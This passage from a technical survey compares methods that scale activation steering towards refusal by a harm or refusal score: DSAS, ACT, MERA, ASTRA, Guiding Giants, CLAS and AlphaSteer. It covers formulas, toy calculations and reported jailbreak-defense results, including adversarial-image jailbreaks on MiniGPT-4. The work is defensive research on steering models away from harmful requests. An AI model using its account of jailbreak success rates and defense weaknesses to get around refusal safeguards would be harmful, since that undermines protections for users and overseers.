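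Steering activations away from the toxic examples also lowers the probe's output at later layers, so the pushes get smaller. This might not happen when a harm probe is paired with a refusal vector. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, so pushing towards refusal would hardly change the harm score, and each later layer would still add its full push.

The team tried refusal sentences as a target in a demonstration that used bananas as a stand-in for harmful content. The source set was 32 sentences about bananas, and the target set was 32 refusals. The control sentences copied the structure of the banana sentences but changed the subject, for example to the scientific name of the domestic cat, so the probe had to learn the topic rather than the sentence pattern. A probe for borderline prompts needs control examples chosen in the same way. In the printed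 examples, the steered model did not refuse. It avoided bananas and wrote about cheese or apples, or drifted into unrelated text.

### Is the probability accurate, and does it need to be?

An appendix reports the DSAS probe's expected calibration error on 600 new comments, half of them toxic. The predictions are grouped into 15 bins by predicted probability, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and its actual share of toxic comments, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. The error was 0.025 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.032 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.049 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the predicted probabilities were off by about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Rescaling the outputs changed these errors by about 0.01 at most.

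The test applied the probe to the average activation of each comment, but DSAS computes its coefficients from the activations of single tokens. The test also pooled the predictions from all layers, so overconfidence at one layer could have cancelled underconfidence at another.

A probe calibrated on a set that is half toxic will overstate the probability wherever toxic text is rare. If 1% of real prompts are harmful, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 1%, and an output of 0.9 to about 8%. If the raw output set the steering strength, a prompt with an output of 0.5 would get half the maximum push despite a 99% chance of being harmless. The threshold of p* = 0.1 from the earlier loss calculation would correspond to an output of about 0.92.

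The DSAS team argues that calibration is useful but not necessary, because the probe only has to rank tokens by how toxic they look and λ sets the overall strength. But ranking doesn't determine the relative strengths. One probe might output 0.9 for a harmful prompt and 0.1 for a harmless one, and another might output 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank the prompts correctly, but if λ is set for each probe so that the harmful prompt gets a coefficient of 0.9, the harmless prompt gets 0.1 with the first probe and 0.6 with the second.

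Even perfect calibration is no reason to make the steering strength proportional to the probability of harm. In the earlier calculation with S-shaped refusal curves, the best coefficient rose only from 0.38 to 0.51 as that probability went from 1% to 50%, while a proportional rule would multiply the coefficient by 50.

To make DSAS stricter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the team also compared giving toxic examples more weight in the probe's training, which shifts its outputs upwards, with raising λ, which scales up all the coefficients. Raising λ gave the better trade-off between toxicity and general ability overall. Because the probabilities rarely reach 1, the team often set λ to 2 where it used 1 for constant steering.

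### One minus the probability

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, start from a probe for the behaviour they want, which is truthfulness, and steer more when its output is low. Their method, ACT, changes the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. For a head's output a, with p(a) as the probe's probability that it is truthful, the update is

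a′ = a + α · (1 − p(a) + β) · v

Here α sets the overall scale and β is a constant offset. With α = 10 and β = 0.1, a head output that scores 0.9 gets a coefficient of 2, and one that scores 0.2 gets 9. Any positive β keeps the coefficient above zero, even when the probe gives the output a probability of 1 of being truthful.

ACT also uses several steering vectors. For each question in the training data, Wang and colleagues subtract the average activation over untruthful answers from the average over truthful ones. They cluster these difference vectors and train a separate set of probes for each cluster. Then they steer the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out data, by default using each probe's weights as v. The printed formula adds the head's original output once per cluster, presumably by mistake, since only the steering terms need summing.

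On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ACT raised LLaMA 7B's share of truthful answers from 24.0% to 58.0%. Steering at a fixed strength reached 29.3% with probe weights and 38.1% with a difference of averages. ACT's gain comes from its several vectors as well as its varying strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

If the probe has only two classes, 1 − p is the probability of the unwanted class. ACT with β = 0 then follows the same formula as DSAS, and they differ in which behaviour counts as wanted. The rule acts like the earlier evidence rule if the wanted property is harmlessness, and like the shortfall rule if it is refusal.

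The formula can also end up steering nearly every token. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried a similar scheme on medical questions, using a probe that estimated whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe gave more than 93% of the intermediate tokens a probability below 0.5, so steering was on almost all the time. Steering only below 0.3 still affected 61% of tokens. On 300 questions, scaling the strength by the probe's output raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and using the stricter threshold raised it by 1.3. Neither gain is convincing on a sample of that size.

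### The smallest step that satisfies a probe

A margin rule sets a target for the probe's output and computes the push needed to reach it. A logistic probe first computes a score, the log-odds

z = w · h + b

where w is its list of weights and b is an offset. It then converts z into a probability. Let u = w/‖w‖ be the unit vector along the weights, with ‖w‖ the length of w. Adding αu to the activation raises the score by α(w · u), which equals α‖w‖. To bring the probability to a target p*, the new score must equal logit(p*) = ln(p*/(1 − p*)). Solving z + α‖w‖ = logit(p*) gives

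α = (logit(p*) − z) / ‖w‖

If the probe's logit is z = −2, its probability is 12%. For a target of p* = 0.9, logit(p*) is 2.2, and with ‖w‖ = 0.5 the step along w is (2.2 + 2)/0.5 ≈ 8.4 units. No shorter step can reach the target, because a step of length α raises z by α‖w‖ times the cosine of its angle to w, and this cosine is below 1 in every direction except that of w.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *RAPTOR* with probes for concepts such as hate speech and sarcasm, and credit it to an earlier method called GCAV. They set negative values of α to zero, so an activation that already meets the target does not change. To suppress a concept instead, they keep only negative values of α.

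The step has two parts. The first, −z/‖w‖ = 4 units in the example, moves the activation to the probe's boundary, where the probability is 50%. The second, logit(p*)/‖w‖ = 4.4 units, moves it past the boundary to a probability of 90%. This second part depends on the size of the weights. A probe with the same boundary but weights twice as large would have z = −4 and ‖w‖ = 1, so the step would be 4 + 2.2 = 6.2 units.

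Gao and colleagues fit their probes with a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. Activations are often almost perfectly separable, and without a penalty the weights would then grow without limit. A heavier penalty tends to produce smaller weights and therefore stronger steering for the same p*. They choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on validation data. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, so choosing it this way doesn't test whether a predicted probability of 90% is right.

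Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, derive the same kind of rule for reducing wrong answers. In their method, MERA, a linear probe predicts the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. They look for the shortest push that brings the predicted error down to a ceiling e. The solution is no push if w · h is already at or below e, and otherwise

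push = ((e − w · h) / ‖w‖²) · w

The formula divides by ‖w‖², while RAPTOR's divides by ‖w‖, because the coefficient here multiplies w itself instead of a unit vector. In the example above, the coefficient would be 4.2/0.25 = 16.8. Since w has length 0.5, the push is again 8.4 units long.

MERA moves each activation just far enough to bring its predicted error down to a set ceiling, whereas fixed-strength steering moves every activation by the same amount. If three activations have predicted errors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the ceiling is 0.4, MERA brings all three to 0.4. A fixed push that lowers each prediction by 0.3 would leave them at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the first would move more than necessary and the last would stay above the ceiling.

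(Anyone implementing MERA should start from the formula above. The paper rewrites it with a maximum where a minimum belongs, which gives zero steering exactly when steering is needed. Its version for a logistic probe subtracts the probability where it should subtract the log-odds.)

Hedström and colleagues choose the ceiling by testing K candidates on N held-out examples. They keep the candidates that raise the accuracy of the model's answers by more than a safety margin of √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)), with δ = 0.01, and use the best of these. If none qualifies, they leave the model unsteered. With 10 candidates, accuracy must improve by more than 6.2 points on 1,000 examples, or more than 12.3 points on 250.

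This step makes MERA less dependent on a calibrated probe than RAPTOR, where the user picks p* and relies on the probe's scale. A refusal scheme could use the same test, with expected loss over harmful and harmless prompts in place of accuracy.

Both methods steer along the probe's own weights, but a direction that detects well does not always steer well. Sadeghi and Becker compared the probe's direction with the difference of averages for steering abstention, where a model says that it doesn't know. On one group of questions, steering Llama along the probe's direction raised abstention by 32 points, compared with 44 for the difference of averages. The two directions did about equally well in Qwen (28 and 30 points) and Gemma (18 each).

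The margin rule can use a different steering vector. For a unit vector s, the denominator becomes w · s:

α = (logit(p*) − z) / (w · s)

In the toy model, the best detector points along (3, 1) and the difference of averages points along (3, 4). The cosine between them is 0.82, so reaching the same target takes a step about 22% longer.

### Three prompts under the three rules

The toy model refuses when the refusal projection x reaches 4, and a coefficient of 1 raises x by 5. Suppose a harm probe gives the probabilities from the earlier comparison of evidence and shortfall, and a refusal probe has log-odds x − 4, so it gives a 50% chance of refusal at the threshold. The probability rule sets the coefficient to twice the probability of harm. The inverse rule, with α = 1 and β = 0, sets it to 1 minus the probability of refusal. The margin rule sets it so that the refusal probe gives a 90% chance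 of refusal.

| Prompt | Flip point | P(harm) | P(refusal) | Probability rule | Inverse rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a jailbreak | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Harmless request in alarming words | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary harmless question | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

All three rules make the model refuse the jailbreak. With the probability rule, the model still answers both harmless prompts. The inverse and margin rules, which use only the refusal probe, make the model refuse every prompt, as the shortfall rule did.

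With a target of 50% instead of 90%, the margin rule gives 0.70, 0.40 and 0.80, which are the flip points. The rule recovers them without steering experiments because the toy refusal probe predicts refusal perfectly. In a real model, the probe's score can reach the target while the reply stays the same, and only testing the replies would show this.

The probability rule succeeds here partly because the harmless request scores so low. If the harm probe gave it 0.35, the model would refuse it whenever the maximum strength λ was at least 0.40/0.35 = 1.14. Refusing the jailbreak takes a λ of at least 0.70/0.60 = 1.17, so any λ large enough to refuse the jailbreak would also refuse the harmless request. An on-off gate with a threshold of 0.5 and a strength of 0.7 would handle both correctly. A strength proportional to the probability works only if every harmful prompt has a higher ratio of probability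 to flip point than every harmless one. A probe can rank the prompts correctly by harm without meeting this condition, which is most likely to fail on borderline prompts.

### Why a harm margin can't steer refusal

If the margin formula uses a harm probe to set the strength of a refusal vector, it steers the safest prompts most, because it measures how far a prompt is from looking harmful. Suppose the harm probe has ‖w‖ = 0.5 and the target is again 0.9. The harm probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to log-odds of 0.4, −2.9 and −4.6, so the steps are 3.6, 10.3 and 13.6 units. The ordinary question, at 0.01, gets nearly four times as much steering as the jailbreak, at 0.60.

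The version that suppresses a concept would steer the harmful prompts, but its steps would be sized to make them look harmless to the probe, so it doesn't solve the problem. If the vector were the harm direction itself, these steps would probably make refusal less likely, since Zhao and colleagues found that adding that direction causes refusals.

The size of the step is also wrong, because dividing by ‖w‖ assumes that the steering vector points along the probe's weights. If the cosine between the two is 0.1, as it is between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, a step of 8.4 units raises the harm score by only 0.42 instead of 4.2. Dividing by w · s instead gives a step of 84 units. Bodin and colleagues' Tülu model already produced many looping replies after a push of about 8 to 11 units, although distances aren't strictly comparable between models and layers.

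The earlier combined rule still works if the margin comes from a refusal probe. For the prompts in the table, steering only those with a harm probability above 0.1 would keep the margin rule's coefficient of 1.14 for the jailbreak and set the other two to zero.

### A projection as the coefficient

ASTRA is the method designed against harmful requests. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) introduces it for vision-language models, which an attacker can jailbreak by making small changes to an image. ASTRA subtracts a harmful direction from the activation instead of adding a refusal vector.

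To find this direction, the team creates 16 adversarial images and hides random parts of each one. A simple linear model then estimates which parts most raise the chance that the reply starts with "Sure". The team records the activation with the whole image, subtracts the activation with those parts hidden, and averages the differences over the images to get v. The steering rule is

h′ = h − α · max(cos(h − h₀, v) · ‖h‖, 0) · v/‖v‖

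The cosine measures how closely the activation's offset from a centre h₀ lines up with v. When the cosine is negative, the coefficient is zero and the activation stays unchanged.

The rule measures each activation's cosine with v from the centre h₀, the average activation over many queries. Suppose v points along (0.6, 0.8) and activations cluster around (20, 20). The activation (23, 24) lies 5 units towards the harmful side, and (17, 16) lies 5 units the other way. Their cosines with v are both about 0.99 when measured from zero, so a rule without the centre would steer both almost equally. The cosines become 1 and −1 when measured from the centre, so only (23, 24) gets any steering.

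The rule multiplies the cosine by the length of h instead of the length of h − h₀, so the coefficient is not quite a projection. For (23, 24), the projection from the centre is 5, but the rule gives 33.2α. For an activation only 0.05 units from the centre in the same direction, it gives 28.3α, so in this example the strength hardly depends on how far the activation has moved. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and vary in most of them, which keeps the cosine small for an activation that has moved only slightly along v. It would still be worth checking the size of the effect before using the rule on borderline prompts.

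ASTRA lowered the success rate of adversarial-image jailbreaks on MiniGPT-4 from 45–54% to 9–15% in tests that used steering vectors built from attacks of the same strength.

A developer could adapt the rule for refusal steering by using the clipped cosine as a harm score and multiplying a refusal vector by it. The result would resemble AdaSteer's clipped line, with a lower bound of zero and a slope chosen by tuning α.

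### A sigmoid with a floor

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer models towards abstention when an image or text doesn't contain enough evidence for an answer. They distinguish this from refusing harmful requests.

Their score comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. They pick features that are more active when the model correctly abstains than when it correctly answers. The score u is the average activity of the top few abstention features at the last token of the prompt. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function that logistic probes also use, converts it into a gate value:

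g = sigmoid((u − τ) / T)

The threshold τ is the midpoint between the average score on prompts where the model abstained and the average on prompts where it answered. The temperature T is a quarter of the gap between these two averages, so the gate can be fitted without a search.

With this T, each group's average score lies half the gap, or 2T, from the midpoint, so g is sigmoid(2) = 0.88 for the average abstaining prompt and sigmoid(−2) = 0.12 for the average answered one. Typical answerable questions therefore get about an eighth of the full steering strength. The strongest single abstention feature in the model's layer 24 averages 19.9 on abstaining prompts and 4.5 on answered ones. A gate based on that feature alone would have τ = 12.2 and T = 3.8, and would still output 0.04 if the feature were inactive.

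Hasanov and colleagues also allow a minimum strength g_min, which changes the gate to g_min + (1 − g_min) · g. With g_min = 0.2, the gate averages 0.30 on answered prompts and 0.90 on abstaining prompts. For refusal, a minimum would guarantee some steering on a jailbreak that the score fails to detect as harmful, but it would also steer every harmless prompt.

In Dr. No, the gate and the steering vector use the same abstention features, so the method steers most strongly where the model already leans towards abstaining. ALTSTEER's refusal gate works similarly and has the same weakness against jailbreaks. Replacing the score with a harm probe's output, while keeping the recipe for τ and T, would give a graded harm gate that needs no flip points. The averages for harmless prompts should then come from harmless prompts that sound alarming, because ordinary questions would set the midpoint too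 low and borderline harmless prompts would get strong steering.

### Which tokens to steer

The methods also steer different tokens, so the strength alone doesn't determine the total amount of steering. Dr. No adds its vector only to the prompt's tokens, ASTRA adds its vector only to the reply's tokens, and DSAS computes a new coefficient for every token.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested steering that starts at the last prompt token and covers far less than the whole reply, sometimes only that token. Across four models and five tasks, these short interventions often kept much of the control of steering the whole reply and did less harm to general ability. They were competitive with methods that vary the strength, including ACT. Some of the damage that a graded coefficient is meant to avoid may therefore come from steering for too long, and a fixed strength applied to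 one token could also avoid it.

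## What changes when the mapping is learned by training?

The formulas in the previous section fix the shape of the mapping and leave a developer one or two numbers to tune. A learned mapping has thousands or millions of parameters, and training sets them all. The meaning of the steering strength then depends on the training target. If the target is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, the mapping becomes a harm detector, and its strengths are graded only because it misses those targets by varying amounts. If the target is the text of a good reply, the mapping can learn how strongly to steer on each prompt, although this did not improve refusal in the main published test.

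### A controller trained on harm labels

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, trained a small neural network, which they call the controller, to choose the strength. Its input is the activation at the last prompt token, taken from every layer in the last third of the model and joined into one long list. A hidden layer of 1,024 units feeds two outputs. One is a single strength s for the prompt, and the other is a weight w for each layer, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. At layer l the steering is

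h′ = h + 2 · s · w_l · v

The factor of 2 is a global scale that they chose on validation data.

Hegazy and colleagues build the refusal vector v in an unusual way, from the model's output embeddings, which are the vectors that the model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They average the embeddings of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", subtract the average for answering phrases such as "Sure", and scale the result to length 1. They use the same vector at every layer, and it pushes directly towards the words of a refusal.

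The controller learns from labelled prompts, with the language model frozen:

loss = ½ · (average of (s − 1)² over harmful prompts) + ½ · (average of s² over harmless prompts)

The harmful prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. If a share p of the training prompts with a given activation are harmful, those prompts contribute p(s − 1)² + (1 − p)s² to the loss, which is smallest when the controller outputs s = p. An ideal controller would therefore output the probability of harm, the same quantity that the DSAS gate uses. This is the evidence rule again, and the training does not depend on how the model replies.

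The loss doesn't contain the layer weights. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the weights learn indirectly, because the same hidden layer feeds both outputs. Training does change that hidden layer, but the connections from it to the layer weights get no gradient, so they should stay near their random starting values. The average weight was 0.509, which is consistent with this because a sigmoid gives 0.5 for an input of zero. However, setting every weight to 0.5 lowered refusal in Llama 3.1 8B from 93.0% to 71.8% on one test set and from 78.9% to 58.6% on another. The average steering strength hardly changed, so its distribution over the layers must matter. The random weights may by chance have been larger in layers where this vector works well, and retraining from several random starts would settle that.

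The main results are refusal rates in percent on ToxicChat (toxic messages from real conversations with chatbots), jailbreak prompts collected online, and AdvBench. Each cell lists the rates for the unsteered model, CAST and the controller, in that order.

| Model | ToxicChat | Jailbreak prompts | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 / 46.0 / 93.0 | 12.2 / 63.9 / 78.9 | 91.5 / 95.7 / 98.8 |
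| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.0 / 39.2 / 91.0 | 12.0 / 63.2 / 78.0 | 91.1 / 93.7 / 98.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 / 43.3 / 95.0 | 14.0 / 64.3 / 81.7 | 10.2 / 91.7 / 98.2 |

The large lead on ToxicChat may be inflated by the way refusals were counted. Hegazy and colleagues first searched each reply for the same phrases they had used to build the vector, and used GPT-4o as a second judge. The phrases include "I don't" and "designed to", which can occur in an ordinary answer, so a vector that makes them more likely can score well on the phrase search even when the model doesn't refuse.

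The controller only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Win rates on AlpacaEval stayed between 49.5% and 49.8%. MMLU scores fell by 2.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.9 in Mistral, and Mistral lost 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. But Hegazy and colleagues did not test the controller on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Since the harmless training prompts were all Alpaca instructions, probably few of them sounded alarming.

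Their sweep over the global scale also shows that the controller doesn't switch off on ordinary prompts. Doubling the scale from 2 to 4 raised refusal on ToxicChat only from 93.0% to 95.1%, but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 49.8% to 42.1%. If s had been zero on the AlpacaEval prompts, changing the scale would not have affected them. Small values of s add up because the software steers all 32 layers. With s = 0.1 and weights around 0.5, each layer adds 0.1 units, for a total of about 3. For comparison, Bodin and colleagues needed about 6.8 units at one layer, with a different vector, to flip half of the ordinary Alpaca prompts.

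### Training on the reply instead of a label

Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS) learns from the effect of steering on the output. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the steering vector v fixed and give each layer its own affine function of the activation:

λ = c · h + b

h′ = h + λv

Here c is a learned weight vector the same length as the activation, and b is a learned offset. The software computes a new coefficient for every token at every layer, and the coefficient can be negative. AdaSteer's lines have the same form before clipping, but the developer picks the direction to read, while CLAS learns it.

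The training data are pairs of a prompt and a reply that shows the wanted behaviour. Hsu and colleagues run the frozen model with steering on and add up how improbable it finds each token of the wanted reply:

loss = − Σ log P(next token of the reply | the prompt and the reply so far)

Training starts with c and b at zero, so the mapping initially does nothing, and then adjusts them by gradient descent through the whole model. To see how this produces a graded strength, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the steering coefficient for one activation h. It is negative if more steering would make the wanted reply more likely. One step with learning rate η changes c by −ηg·h and b by −ηg.

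This example uses one layer and two invented training prompts. The harmful prompt has activation (1, 2) and should be refused, with g = −1. The harmless prompt has activation (2, 0) and should be answered normally, with g = +1. With η = 0.1, the first step gives c = 0.1 × (1, 2) − 0.1 × (2, 0) = (−0.1, 0.2), and b stays at zero. The harmful prompt now gets a coefficient of 0.3 and the harmless one −0.2.

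Once the model assigns the wanted reply a very high probability, g approaches zero and the coefficient stops growing. Training therefore does little to push the strength far past the flip point, so CLAS comes closest of these methods to fitting flip points, and it needs no sweep over strengths. The choice of pairs matters, though, because if every wanted reply were a refusal, a large constant b would satisfy the loss, and nothing would train the mapping to avoid steering harmless prompts toward refusal.

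Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks and four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had only 10 prompt–reply pairs, plus 50 to 200 labelled prompts for extracting the steering vector, and 50 test prompts. CLAS averaged 83.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 73.8% for the same vectors at one fixed strength, and 86.5% against 65.1% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The gain varied greatly by task. These are averages over the four models:

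| Task | CLAS | Fixed strength |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | 76.0 | 42.0 |
| Answering requests the model normally refuses | 80.3 | 62.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Refusing toxic prompts | 94.5 | 95.0 |

Fixed-strength steering already scored 95% on refusal, so a graded strength had almost no room to improve on it. CLAS also did not clearly reduce the side effects. When Hsu and colleagues steered a model towards refusal and then ran it on the other tasks, CLAS and fixed-strength steering preserved performance about equally well.

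Tuning the layers separately may also account for some of the average gains. The fixed-strength baseline uses one coefficient for all layers, but activations vary in size between layers, so even a constant coefficient per layer could have closed part of the gap. Hsu and colleagues give this as one reason why DSAS did hardly better than a fixed strength in their tests (75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B). Their other reason, that the DSAS gate learns when to steer rather than which coefficient steers best, applies equally to the Guiding Giants controller.

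Training the coefficients was much faster than searching for a fixed strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, training took 195 seconds per task, while the grid search took 3,910 seconds because testing each value required generating full replies.

A large CLAS coefficient does not necessarily mean a large push towards refusal. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vectors with random directions in Llama 3.1 8B, the random directions scored 24.7% at a fixed strength but 63.1% with CLAS. With CLAS, they were also competitive with the proper vectors on six tasks, including refusal. The varying coefficient probably carries information about the prompt that later layers can use regardless of the steering direction.

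### Pulling the strength towards a target

An extension from October 2026 puts a target strength back into the training. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, found that CLAS mappings could collapse to very small coefficients or stop steering altogether. They add a penalty:

loss = reply loss + m · average of (λ − λ*)²

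The average runs over layers and tokens. The target λ* is the best constant strength for that model, and m sets how hard the penalty pulls. If the reply loss near its minimum behaves like k(λ − λ₀)², the best coefficient becomes

λ = (k·λ₀ + m·λ*) / (k + m)

If k = m and the target is 1, a token that needs a coefficient of only 0.2 gets 0.6. A larger m moves every coefficient closer to the target, until the method is the same as fixed-strength steering.

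The penalised version beat a constant strength by 1.3 to 21.9 points across nine models, with results averaged over nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, including refusal. Removing the penalty lowered the scores substantially. The penalised version also did less damage to general knowledge than a constant strength. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, two Llama models averaged 70.7% accuracy without steering, 68.1% with the learned coefficients and 62.3% with a constant coefficient.

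The penalty suits a behaviour that every reply should show, such as writing in Arabic. For refusal, it would pull the coefficient towards λ* on harmless prompts too. A refusal version would need a second target, zero, for harmless prompts, which would add a scaled copy of the Guiding Giants loss to the reply loss.

Gurgurov and colleagues also trained several mappings together, so that each one learns with the other vectors in place. On combinations of a language and a behaviour, separately trained mappings scored 64.8% and jointly trained mappings scored 82.5%. A refusal mapping trained on its own will probably have a similar problem when combined with other steering, because the other vectors change the activations that determine the refusal strength.

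### A matrix that ignores harmless prompts

*AlphaSteer*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has no separate strength function. For a steered layer whose activations have d numbers, it learns a matrix Δ with d rows and d columns:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix should map every harmless activation to zero, so that steering leaves that activation unchanged, and every harmful activation to the refusal vector r. The overall scale λ is the same for all prompts.

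Let H_b be the matrix whose columns are the activations of harmless prompts. The first requirement is ΔH_b = 0, which holds when each row of Δ is perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of H_b. To find it, the *AlphaSteer* team computes H_b·H_bᵀ and splits it into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each one is the sum of the squared coordinates of the harmless activations along it, so an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that harmless prompts never use. With those eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Û, the projection

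P = ÛÛᵀ

deletes everything in an activation except its component in the null space. Writing Δ = MP then guarantees that ΔH_b = 0, whatever the matrix M is.

The second requirement determines M. Let the columns of H_m be harmful activations, and let R be a matrix with r in every column. AlphaSteer solves a regularised least-squares problem:

minimise ‖MPH_m − R‖² + ρ‖MP‖²

The first term measures how far the harmful activations land from the refusal vector. The second keeps the matrix small to limit overfitting, and ρ sets its weight. The solution is

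M = R·H_mᵀ·P · (P·H_m·H_mᵀ·P + ρP)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that also exists for matrices with no ordinary one. (The preprint prints the two norms without squares, but this solution belongs to the squared version.) A computer gets the answer in one calculation, with no gradient descent and no replies to generate.

### The score inside the matrix

AlphaSteer has no probe and no threshold, yet its strength is graded, and the formula explains why. All the columns of R are the same vector r, so R·H_mᵀ equals r times the sum of the harmful activations. The whole matrix then reduces to Δ = r·qᵀ, with

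q = P · (P·H_m·H_mᵀ·P + ρP)⁺ · P · (sum of the harmful activations)

Steering adds λ(q · h)r, where r is the refusal vector and q · h is a linear score like a probe's, but with no offset.

In two dimensions, suppose that the harmless training activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), the harmful ones are (4, 5) and (4, 3), and r is the toy model's refusal vector (3, 4). The second coordinate is zero in every harmless activation, so P keeps it and deletes the first. The harmful activations become (0, 5) and (0, 3). With ρ = 6, the second entry of q is (5 + 3)/(25 + 9 + 6) = 0.2, so q = (0, 0.2). The table applies this to old and new prompts with λ = 1. It uses the toy model's projection, and the model refuses when that projection reaches 4.

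| Prompt | Activation | Strength q · h | Vector added | Projection before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in training | (4, 5) | 1.0 | (3, 4) | 5.8 → 10.8 |
| Harmful, in training | (4, 3) | 0.6 | (1.8, 2.4) | 4.2 → 7.2 |
| Harmful, in mild words | (3, 1) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 → 3.0 |
| Harmless, slightly unusual | (2, 0.5) | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 → 1.5 |
| Harmless, ordinary | (5, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2.4 → 2.4 |

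The least-squares target was a strength of 1 for both harmful training prompts. A linear function that is zero on the harmless line can't give them both exactly 1, so one gets 1.0 and the other 0.6, and anything nearer the line gets less. The strengths are graded because the mapping is linear, even though it was fitted to on-off targets.

As with other rules based on evidence, the prompts that the toy model already refuses get the most steering. The mildly worded harmful request needs a steering strength of 0.4 but gets 0.2. Raising λ to 2 makes the model refuse it, while the ordinary harmless prompt still gets exactly zero. A sigmoid gate would always steer the harmless prompt slightly, because its output is never exactly zero, and a larger scale would increase that steering. But AlphaSteer has no upper bound on the strength, and it pushes activations with a negative second coordinate away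 from refusal.

The null space is less clear-cut in real activations. If the unusual harmless prompt (2, 0.5) joins the training set, the two eigenvalues become about 18.1 and 0.19. Since neither is zero, there is strictly no null space left, so P is zero and AlphaSteer steers nothing. To get any steering, the developer has to choose a cutoff below which eigenvalues are treated as zero. A higher cutoff allows more steering of harmful prompts but gives unusual harmless prompts less protection. Borderline prompts make this trade-off sharper, because the more alarming-sounding harmless prompts the training set contains, the fewer directions remain in which a harmful prompt can still score.

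AlphaSteer reports that, in its own tests, its method produced more refusals across a range of jailbreaks than earlier activation steering methods and left general capabilities largely intact. Its plots of activations before and after steering show that activations from harmless prompts stayed almost where they were as the steering strength λ increased, whereas Surgical, a method that edits the refusal vector and then adds it to every prompt's activations, moved them considerably.

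*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that take images. Under the strongest adversarial images, this version allowed 7.3% of jailbreak attempts on MiniGPT-4, compared with 9.1% for ASTRA. On two other models, under a weaker attack, the gaps were 0.5 and 2.2 points. The paper also adds a term meant to suppress harmful directions, but as printed it rewards steering vectors that resemble those directions, so its sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

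### Size, data and inspection

| | Guiding Giants controller | CLAS | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | about 42 million in total | 131,104 in total | 16.8 million per steered layer |
| Data for the mapping | prompts labelled harmful or harmless | 10 prompt–reply pairs | 14,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful prompts |
| What sets the strength | one number per prompt and 32 layer weights | one number per layer and token | one number per activation, hidden in a matrix product |

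The first row follows from the size of the activations. The controller takes 4,096 numbers from each of 10 layers, and each of these 40,960 inputs connects to all 1,024 hidden units. CLAS has 4,096 weights and an offset in each of 32 layers.

The July 2026 version of *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) argues that AlphaSteer is prone to overfitting on small datasets because its number of parameters grows with the square of the activation's length. DSAS fits only six numbers per layer and, in its own comparison, reports a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability than AlphaSteer's. The AlphaSteer preprint came out before DSAS and doesn't address this criticism directly, although it includes a penalty term that is meant to prevent overfitting.

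By the algebra above, for a given r, the 4,096 numbers in q determine the 16.8 million entries of the matrix, so AlphaSteer has about as many free parameters as an ordinary linear probe with no dimension reduction. It can still overfit when there are too few harmless prompts. With only 32 harmless sentences, as in the DSAS experiments, the harmless activations span at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions, so at least 4,064 directions would count as unused by harmless prompts simply because the sample didn't cover them. A new harmless prompt would have components along most of those directions, and the constraint would not protect it. The penalty term doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the matrix without improving the estimate of the null space. AlphaSteer used 14,000 harmless prompts, over three times the number of dimensions.

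The DSAS paper also points out that its gate shows which tokens are steered and by how much. AlphaSteer's steering strength is just as easy to recover once one knows that the matrix has this form. The dot product of Δh with r, divided by the squared length of r, gives q · h. For the second row of the toy table, this is (1.8 × 3 + 2.4 × 4)/25 = 0.6.

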